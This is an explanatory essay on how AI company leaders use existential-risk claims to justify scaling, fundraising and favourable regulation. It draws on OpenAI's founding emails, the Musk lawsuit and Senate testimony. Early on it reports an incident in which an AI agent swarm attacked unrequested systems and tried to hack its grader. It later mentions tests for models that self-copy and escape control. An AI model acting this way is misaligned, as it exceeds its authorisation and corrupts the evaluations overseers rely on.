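# How AI developers use existential stakes to justify scaling and concentrated power

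## The claims, what is asked for, and two ways of reading them

Since about 2015, the heads of several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said publicly that the technology they are building could kill everyone or end free societies. They also ask for money, chips, data, favourable laws or control over the technology, and they often cite the danger as a reason to grant the request. Claims of existential stakes, meaning that an outcome decides whether humanity or free society survives, have thus become an argument for building more AI as well as for building it cautiously. Critics and defenders disagree about whether the speakers believe these claims, profit from making them, or both.

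Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published two essays in the autumn of 2026 that warned of catastrophic risks from AI but opposed halting its development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, discussed at length a recent incident at a competitor, OpenAI. A swarm of AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei wrote that a more capable one with equally bad aims "could have caused catastrophic damage", and he feared that within six to twelve months one might be able to take over the entire internet. Yet *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".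 Amodei argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

OpenAI does the same as Amodei in *People must remain in control of the future*, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman signed on 30 November 2026. It gives human control over the future as the reason both to keep building smarter AI and to limit how smart it becomes. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, the journalist Frank Landymore (2026) wrote that it read like a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

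### Frontier developers and the cost of scaling

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The most relevant here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. All four use scaling, which means making models more capable by training them with more computing power, data and money.

A language model is a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Researchers found that the prediction error falls in regular patterns, called scaling laws, as computing power grows. To cut the error by the same proportion again, a developer has to multiply its computing power again, so costs multiply at each step. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that more than a decade of evidence supports the scaling laws. If they hold for only another year or two, he expects what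 he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The developer must also pay for much of the hardware, buildings and electricity before the new model earns anything. Tharin Pillay, in *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*, put spending on scaling in 2025 at hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that cannot raise the next, larger sum falls behind the frontier, however good its intentions, so it must keep raising money. Investors need a reason to think the product will be worth what few products have ever been worth. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, described the business model as still speculative while OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar share offerings.

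The companies say they are working towards two stages of AI ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. Company leaders use both words loosely, and Amodei prefers "powerful AI". The distinction matters because AGI would be enough to disrupt labour markets and the military balance, while the fear of losing control is mostly about superintelligence, which people could neither check nor outwit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that even a perfectly aligned system, one with the aims its makers intended, might be impossible to control if it were too far beyond human understanding.

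### Three claims that often travel together

**AI could destroy humanity.** In 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In early 2025, Musk put the chance of annihilation at 20%. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Pillay collects all three examples. Taken alone, this claim is a reason to slow down or stop, regardless of who is ahead.

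**A rival's AI would destroy freedom.** Here the danger comes from the AI's owner, and the AI may work exactly as the owner wishes. Amodei describes an automated drone army that would carry out unlawful orders trained soldiers might refuse, and a surveillance system that could piece together every citizen's private life from widely available information. He has in mind both foreign autocracies and elected governments that want to entrench themselves. For Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the threat is any single company or government that controls advanced AI, and the remedy is to spread it widely through open-source models. The usual conclusion, though, is that the right side should hurry and keep chips away from the wrong one.

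**Delaying AI would forfeit immense benefits.** Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Sundar Pichai of Google told a summit in Paris in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Satya Nadella of Microsoft recalled how late the industrial revolution reached the places where he grew up, and said he was not at all worried about AGI arriving fast. This is not strictly a claim of existential stakes, since humanity's survival does not depend on these benefits, but it implies that caution would let people die whom AI could have saved.

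One person can hold all three without contradiction, since they describe different possible futures, but they can justify different courses of action. People who fear extinction assume that perhaps nobody can control the technology, while those who fear a rival assume that the rival can. Amodei has described his decisions as balanced "on the edge of a knife", because humanity may lose control if AI is built too fast and "the authoritarian countries could win" if it is built too slowly. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Pillay she found it odd that some leaders expect AI to be brilliant enough to solve the world's problems in ways nobody has thought of, but not brilliant enough to escape the constraints people put on it.

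A leader can easily move from one claim to another in a single speech. The first can cause alarm, the second can add urgency and the third can win goodwill, and the leader can then ask for something that only one of them supports.

### The "better us than them" argument

What joins the danger to the request is an argument that developers seldom set out in full. Its steps are these:

1. Some developer will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one company decides.
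2. The result could be a catastrophe, either because people lose control of the AI or because its owner uses it to dominate everyone else.
3. How likely a catastrophe is depends on who builds the AI and how.
4. We would build it more carefully, or use it more justly, than those who would otherwise lead.
5. Only a developer at or near the frontier can do much to change the outcome.
6. Staying there takes money, chips, data and laws that leave room to build.
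7. Therefore it is better for the world that we have these things and keep building.

When "we" means a company, "they" are its competitors and the request goes mainly to investors and recruits. "We" can also mean a country, which puts competing American firms on the same side, and the request then goes to the government.

Most of the premises appear in some form in Amodei's essays. On the first, he writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The third is central to his case for having founded Anthropic. He writes that people who ask whether to build AI tend to imagine a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, when the odds depend on what builders and governments choose to do.

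The fifth premise has two versions. In one, the careful developer must reach the goal before the careless one. In the other, it only needs to be prominent enough for competitors to copy its practices. Amodei calls the second version the "Race to the Top", and he denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He gives the example of asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies soon take an interest in the practice.

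The argument is comparative. Someone can accept it while thinking the odds are poor, as long as they think the odds would be worse if others developed AI. The premises don't mention AI's benefits. Those become relevant when someone proposes that everybody stop together, since the only objection in the first premise is that this can't be done. This may be why Amodei used both "infeasible" and "undesirable" in November. The first depends on the existence of rivals, and the second depends partly on the good that AI would do.

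### The strategic and the sincere reading

On the strategic reading, AI leaders make or maintain claims of existential stakes because the claims bring them money, power or favourable rules. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the benefits that critics point to. They say talk of extinction advertises the technology as powerful and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. It also gives company executives a leading voice on regulation, and may produce red tape that only large firms can afford. Finally, it makes the work sound important to recruits and the potential returns sound large to investors.

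The sincere reading is that the speakers believe the claims and act on them, even if they also benefit. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" their technology might kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that this "is not a marketing stunt."

Serazio, who studies media and culture at Boston College, replied that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, "intentional or not". He joked that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely deal with your email. His reply is sound as far as it goes. Why someone repeats a claim, to whom and how often, is a separate question from whether they believe it. A founder may sincerely come to fear AI and then find that voicing the fear brings opportunities. Investors also influence which founders get funded. If they prefer founders who think the technology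 will change everything, the industry will fill up with believers without anyone having to lie.

Coverage of a long essay that Amodei published in January 2026 shows that one text can support both readings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning of "civilization-level damage" from someone in a position to know. Quartz read it as both a threat assessment and a "positioning statement".

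Neither reading settles whether the danger is real, because a cynical warning about extinction may happen to be true and a sincere one may be wrong. Bristow and colleagues report that some critics ask only for an admission that such talk benefits technology companies, whether or not the concern is valid.

The two readings imply different behavior when belief and advantage conflict, since a person who believes in the danger should sometimes give something up because of it. Economists call an act a costly signal if it sacrifices money or advantage that a speaker would be unlikely to give up without believing the claim. A conditional promise is a weak signal. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI impossible, and Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but such statements require little sacrifice until the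 condition is met.

### Regulatory capture, criti-hype and securitisation

Three older ideas help to describe what claims of existential stakes can do, whatever the speaker's motive.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the firms they regulate, often by keeping out competitors. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) traces the idea to the economist George Stigler in 1971 and illustrates it with the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010. The agency had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from oil companies. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the process "need not be a corrupt one". Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition, which appears in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. In *How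 Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use the term only when industry turns regulation towards private welfare and away from public welfare. The narrower definition is more useful here, since almost any company that testifies before a legislature would fall under the broader one.

AI is prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know far more than the officials who would regulate them. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the people who have it. When Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, 15 named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, more than named any other. Claiming that AI could end humanity is a strong form of agenda-setting because most other subjects seem minor in comparison. The experts worried mainly about missing rules, weak rules, or rules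 that emphasize some goals at the expense of others. So a company may be seeking capture whether it asks for regulation or fights it.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on and adds to the hype around the technology it attacks. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of a US senator who worried that emotion-recognition software would let governments pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. The senator assumed that the software works, which is what its makers want buyers to think. Vinsel's critic is usually an outsider who helps the seller by mistake, whereas AI leaders who warn about AI are also selling it.

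The charge fits less well now that the technology's actual powers are closer to the ones people fear. Landymore mentions an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and a critic in late 2026 can no longer dismiss talk of powerful AI as myth. The charge is still stronger against confident forecasts of what the next models will do.

The concept of securitisation comes from international relations. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the "Copenhagen School" set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains its parts. Someone with authority, the securitising actor, declares that something with a claim to survival, the referent object, faces an existential threat. The actor asks an audience to accept emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Until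 the audience agrees, the declaration is only a "securitising move". Terrorism is the standard example. It kills far fewer people than road traffic, but after September 2001 governments used it to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

In the case of AI, the actor is a company head, the referent object is humanity or the free world, and the audience is a legislature, a ministry or the public. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) treats stories of existential risk from AI as securitising moves that mobilise political attention, authority and resources. Securitisation theory describes how people come to treat something as a threat to survival, but it doesn't settle whether they are right to, and some of its critics think climate change should be treated this way. A speaker can also invoke catastrophe while asking for ordinary measures. Amodei wants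 the government to test frontier models and block dangerous ones, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. That is normal lawmaking, although he adds that AI may one day look more like weaponisable nuclear material and call for harsher measures.

### Four questions for each case

General arguments about motive do not get far without cases, and four questions make the cases comparable.

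- **What did the speaker say?** The wording matters, and so do the date and the audience, because extinction, a rival's victory and lost benefits support different conclusions.
- **What did the speaker request?** This means what the speaker wanted from investors, lawmakers or the public while invoking existential stakes: capital, chips, data, a licensing law, an exemption, or a say over who may use a model. Sometimes the request stands in the same document as the warning. Sometimes it went to a different audience.
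- **What did the speaker obtain?** Many requests fail, and a warning that brought its author nothing is awkward for the strategic reading, though not fatal to it, since people also try things that do not work. Success proves little about motive either. A sincere person can be persuasive.
- **What shows whether the speaker believed it?** Private letters and messages count for more than speeches, especially if the writer did not expect them to become public. So do costly signals, and so does conduct that points the other way. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Pillay of several occasions when AI teams had to cut corners and skip steps to beat a competitor to launch day.

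## OpenAI's founding: fear of Google as a reason to raise billions

Elon Musk sued OpenAI and his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024, and years of emails among the three men and Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, became court exhibits. OpenAI published more emails in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, presents both sets in date order. The founders feared that Google would build AGI first and control it. Over four years they used that fear to justify sharing their research, then planning to withhold it, and then raising billions from investors.

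### Openness as the answer to Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up-like pay if the project worked. The email contains most of the "better us than them" argument, but no reason to think that the new group would behave better than Google.

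A month later Altman proposed that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" whenever the answer was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The first plan for keeping AGI away from one company would have left those decisions to five unelected men.

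In public, the founders offered openness as the safeguard. In his draft of the December 2015 launch announcement, Altman promised to spread AI as broadly as possible so that it would not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". Brockman later explained the reasoning to a fact-checker at *Wired*, saying that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check.

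Openness also helped with hiring. Musk told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". He had objected to announcing $100 million because it would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment instead and promised to cover whatever others did not. The donations fell far short. According to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million, and all other donors together gave over $90 million.

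The founders' private fear of Google seems real. In February 2016, when Brockman asked how much to offer recruits, Musk told him to go higher. Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory under Demis Hassabis, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". The message is hard to explain as advertising, because Musk was writing to two colleagues who needed no persuading and, as the main donor, was losing money by acting on the fear.

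### Reasons to be less open

Three weeks after the launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the archive warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might make the world less safe. Sutskever answered for the group on 2 January 2016. He argued that if there were a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow very quickly once it passes some threshold, and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that as the group came nearer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI maintains that Musk agreed some development should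 be closed, according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails*.

Brockman's answer to *Wired* that March was consistent with this email but less complete. He said that OpenAI might one day hold back a potentially dangerous technology, but he did not mention that the founders valued openness partly as a way to recruit people.

In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, gave Musk a different argument for secrecy. Sutskever had wanted to keep research from reckless outsiders. Karpathy argued that a laboratory that publishes its work but cannot match Google's spending may be "making things worse", because Google can copy any advance at once and apply it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". When OpenAI announced that April that it expected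 to publish less in future, it cited only safety and security.

### The cost of competing, and the quarrel over control

The founders began to talk seriously about outside capital in 2017, after Sutskever reported that laboratories had learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, a hundred times larger than one machine could run. Until then, Google's extra machines had let it run more experiments but not larger ones, so a university could keep up. Now the smallest competitive cluster was 10 to 100 times larger. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI teams, had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware.

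He also wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", which is a larger ambition than providing a counterweight to Google. If it is dangerous for any single company to lead, the same objection applies to OpenAI, unless its owners can be trusted.

In July Musk forwarded a news article about China's plans for AI and called it "[m]aybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and outlined a plan for the non-profit to become a for-profit in 2018 and eventually a government project. The founders had already been discussing a for-profit company for a week, so the Chinese threat strengthened a conclusion they were reaching because of Google.

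The talks broke down over who would run the new company. On 13 September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though this would "change quickly" as the board grew to perhaps 16 members and his influence fell to 25%. A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman a message with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and so thought it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had convinced them that absolute control mattered a great deal to him.

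They questioned Altman too. They did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive so much, since his stated reasons had changed, and they asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that they had not raised the question of control earlier because of the prospect of a financial return within two or three years.

The message is among the best evidence in the archive for the sincere reading. The senders applied the argument against Google to their own side, admitted an unflattering motive, and risked losing their largest donor. Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" by paying for their start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

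### Billions a year

The non-profit still needed far more money than donors had given. The founders considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens, but members of the safety team objected and Musk decided it would ruin OpenAI's credibility. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He then endorsed Karpathy's proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla and pay for its research with Tesla's revenue.

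Brockman wanted to expand OpenAI instead. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he told Musk. To keep it, he wrote, they should try their best to remain a non-profit and put more effort into safety, since "[i]t doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He evidently meant this, but he also saw a good reputation as a competitive asset. The same email shows why staying a non-profit was difficult. The people he and Sutskever had persuaded that AGI might arrive within ten years had an appetite for donations, but a "very large appetite for investments".

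Musk left the board in February 2018 and no longer had a vote. In an email on 26 December, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its resources and execution changed dramatically. He wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI (2024) gives this email a prominent place in its defence, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The email shows that Musk thought charity on the existing scale was hopeless, but not that he approved of the company OpenAI went on to create.

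### The Charter and the capped-profit company

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, between Musk's departure and that email. The Charter states OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that a race in the late stages of AGI development might leave no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

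This promise addresses a weakness in the "better us than them" argument, which is that a second careful developer mostly adds pressure to hurry when the leader is also careful. But the wording left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was value-aligned, and seven months earlier two of its founders had described the head of the leading laboratory as a possible dictator. In the Charter, OpenAI also committed to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", reasoning that advocacy alone would not be enough, and said it would need "substantial resources".

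Altman sent Musk the plan for raising billions in March 2019. According to his draft announcement, OpenAI had not been able to raise enough as a non-profit and had feared that becoming an ordinary for-profit would mean giving up its mission. So it created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns above the caps would belong to the non-profit. The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors also signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost their money.

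OpenAI's cap on investor returns, set at 100 times the investment, would hardly matter in an ordinary business, since very few investments ever reach that limit. It matters only if the company might come to own a large share of the world's wealth, which its founders thought AGI could bring. OpenAI could therefore offer investors an enormous return and still present the arrangement as restraint. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the cap as a way to remove the incentive to chase unlimited value and deploy something "catastrophically dangerous".

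Reid Hoffman and Khosla Ventures led the first funding round. Microsoft made its first investment later in 2019, and by 2023 it had put in $13 billion in total, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026). In 2016 Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement. By 2019 OpenAI, which was founded to keep AGI out of Google's hands, was relying on Microsoft for money and computers.

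### What the lawsuit exposed, and what it left out

Musk says he paid for a charity meant to counterbalance Google, and that Altman and Brockman turned it into a business that made them rich. His lawyers told the jury that the founders had moved staff and intellectual property out of the non-profit until it was a "shell", and that they abandoned openness and safety after a $10 billion Microsoft deal in 2023. OpenAI says Musk agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit company, demanded to control it, left when the others refused, and sued once he had his own competitor, xAI. It also says he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and talked about his children controlling AGI. Those remarks come from OpenAI's recollection of the negotiations, not from Musk's emails.

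Musk and OpenAI each quoted the record to suit themselves. In a filing, Musk said he had insisted on a 2017 call that OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints the notes of the call, in which Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit" to such an endeavour in the form of a corporation. He added that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". The filing also quoted Brockman's private journal, including a line saying it would be "morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk. In context, Brockman was giving himself a reason not to do it. But the same entry is still awkward for OpenAI, because Brockman also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that Musk could correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end".

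The copies do not always match. On OpenAI's website, Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, says he was "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60% of the equity, which makes the statement sound like an admission from his side. The LessWrong archive attributes the same line to Brockman. The archive also includes Brockman's remark that Hassabis had created an industry body "to steal OpenAI's thunder", which is missing from OpenAI's page.

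Other gaps in the archive are harder to fill. The founders settled a great deal by telephone and in person, and in December 2018 Altman told Musk that he would rather not discuss fundraising or hardware by email. Much of the founders' reasoning depended on the belief that Hassabis might become a dictator, but the archive contains nothing from Google's side, so its only support for that belief is the word of his competitors.

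The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). When Musk's lawyer said that everyone could die because of AI, she found it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field. She added that some people "do not want to put the future of humanity in Mr Musk's hands" (quoted in TechRadar, *This is a real risk, we all could die*).

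On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their finding and dismissed the case. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit. The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust. Musk announced an appeal.

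### What became of the non-profit's control

The capped-profit design did not last. *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk* (Ghaffary, 2024) reported that in December 2024 the board was weighing a more conventional corporation alongside a non-profit arm. By January 2026 OpenAI described itself as a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and a "controlling" non-profit that owned about $130 billion of the corporation's shares. The non-profit, once entitled to all profits above the caps, was now one of several shareholders.

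OpenAI itself uses the word "controlling", but formal control means little if a board cannot use it. The non-profit's directors tried to use theirs in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman. Staff and investors revolted, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The sums at stake have since grown. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion.

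OpenAI's stated commitments changed over the same period. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the statement year by year and shows that in 2024 OpenAI cut it to a single sentence that didn't mention safety. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) still warned against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, and defended "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" as a route to universal prosperity. But Euronews (2026) pointed out that the principles omitted the Charter's promise to step aside for a safer project. Altman wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts". The Charter was still on OpenAI's website after the new principles appeared. OpenAI had made the promise in 2018, when nobody was close to AGI and it required no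 sacrifice, and left it out of the principles when rivals were coming close enough for it to matter.

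## Developers who ask to be regulated, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's founders had used the danger of AI mainly to persuade one another, their recruits and their investors. On 16 May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, Altman made the argument to a US Senate subcommittee and asked lawmakers to regulate companies like his own. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large corporations ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Critics soon called such requests attempts at regulatory capture. Whether they were right depends largely on who would have paid to comply with each proposed rule and which competitors it would have stopped.

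### A licence for the most capable models

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific rules. Altman proposed three, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. A new agency would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, such as copying themselves and escaping their developer's control. Independent experts would check the results. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested licensing or registration for both developing and releasing such models.

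Altman told the senators that a limit on computing power would be the easiest threshold to define, but he preferred a list of abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. He wanted regulation to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and to leave room for start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers. He said the licence was meant for future systems on the way to AGI, and that existing models did not need it. OpenAI was not yet training a successor to GPT-4, its best model, and had no plans to do so in the next six months, so the scheme would have placed little burden on it at first.

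A threshold based on ability would have let small firms keep working below it, but a start-up that caught up with OpenAI would have needed a licence just as it became a serious competitor, and would have had fewer lawyers and testers to help it get one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman and also wanted a new agency, warned of rules so burdensome "that only the big players can do it". Altman had raised the same danger a moment earlier. But when Senator Cory Booker asked about concentration, Altman saw some benefit in having fewer companies to watch at the leading edge, as long as consumers still had a choice. Senator Josh Hawley expected the industry to capture any agency, and preferred to let injured people sue.

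Altman said little about extinction. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his "biggest nightmare". Altman talked about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Marcus later told the senators that Altman's sincerity was plain to someone sitting next to him. Demeanour is weak evidence, but Marcus had criticised OpenAI in his opening remarks and had no obvious reason to flatter Altman.

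Two weeks later Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority". The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories. The statement contains no request for a law or an agency, so people who disagreed about policy could all sign it and add their own requests. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent academics in the field, which makes it hard to argue that the companies invented the fear.

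### OpenAI's lobbying in Europe

OpenAI had been less eager for rules in Brussels. The European Union was drafting its AI Act, which sets strict transparency, traceability and human oversight requirements for "high risk" systems. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. In a seven-page paper from September 2022, OpenAI told officials that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system "by itself". It opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check. Finally, it wanted to be able to make safety updates without waiting for a long official assessment.

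In June 2023, the European Parliament approved a version of the Act that left out the amendment and set a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large quantities of data. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so the documents do not show how much difference OpenAI made. Both companies wanted the heaviest duties to fall on business customers that put AI to a risky use, rather than on the often larger firms that build general-purpose systems.

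The paper predates both ChatGPT and the Senate hearing, and OpenAI told TIME that the Act had changed substantially since then. But in the same month as his testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon took the remark back. A company can coherently want licences for dangerous future models and light rules for present ones, but that is also the least expensive position for a company whose income comes from present models. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but opposed making them a legal minimum.

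### The charge from Ng and LeCun

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and once taught Altman at Stanford, accused large technology companies in October 2023 of "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open source. Business Insider reported that he said lobbyists used this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as the people "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post quoted by Futurism. He also attacked the "better us than them" argument directly, saying it was "incredibly arrogant" of the leading companies to believe that only they could be trusted to develop AI safely. But LeCun had an interest too, since Meta relied on open-source models, as The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism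 is overblown* points out.

Some of the record does not fit Ng and LeCun's charge that companies wanted strict rules in order to block competitors. Altman had written about AI's threat to humanity in 2015, before OpenAI had any product to protect, and in 2023 he asked senators to spare open-source work. The lobbying that Perrigo documented was for weaker rules on OpenAI.

Their point about open source is stronger. Altman's exemption covered only models below the threshold, and Meta was trying to build models that would compete with the best. Open-source developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. An agency that could withdraw licences would therefore have had good reason to refuse one to an open model near the frontier, and OpenAI would have gained from the refusal. By then Sutskever thought open-sourcing powerful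 AI was a mistake, but Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Congress did not create the agency, so no developer had to apply for a licence.

### Altman's testimony against prior approval

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing about winning the AI race against China. According to Coconote's transcript, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. Goldman (2025) noted in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S* that Altman's 2023 testimony had mentioned safety dozens of times and that the subject was now largely absent. Altman asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", along with more chips, training data, energy and supercomputers.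 According to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, he also suggested that the industry could be trusted to work out the right standards on its own.

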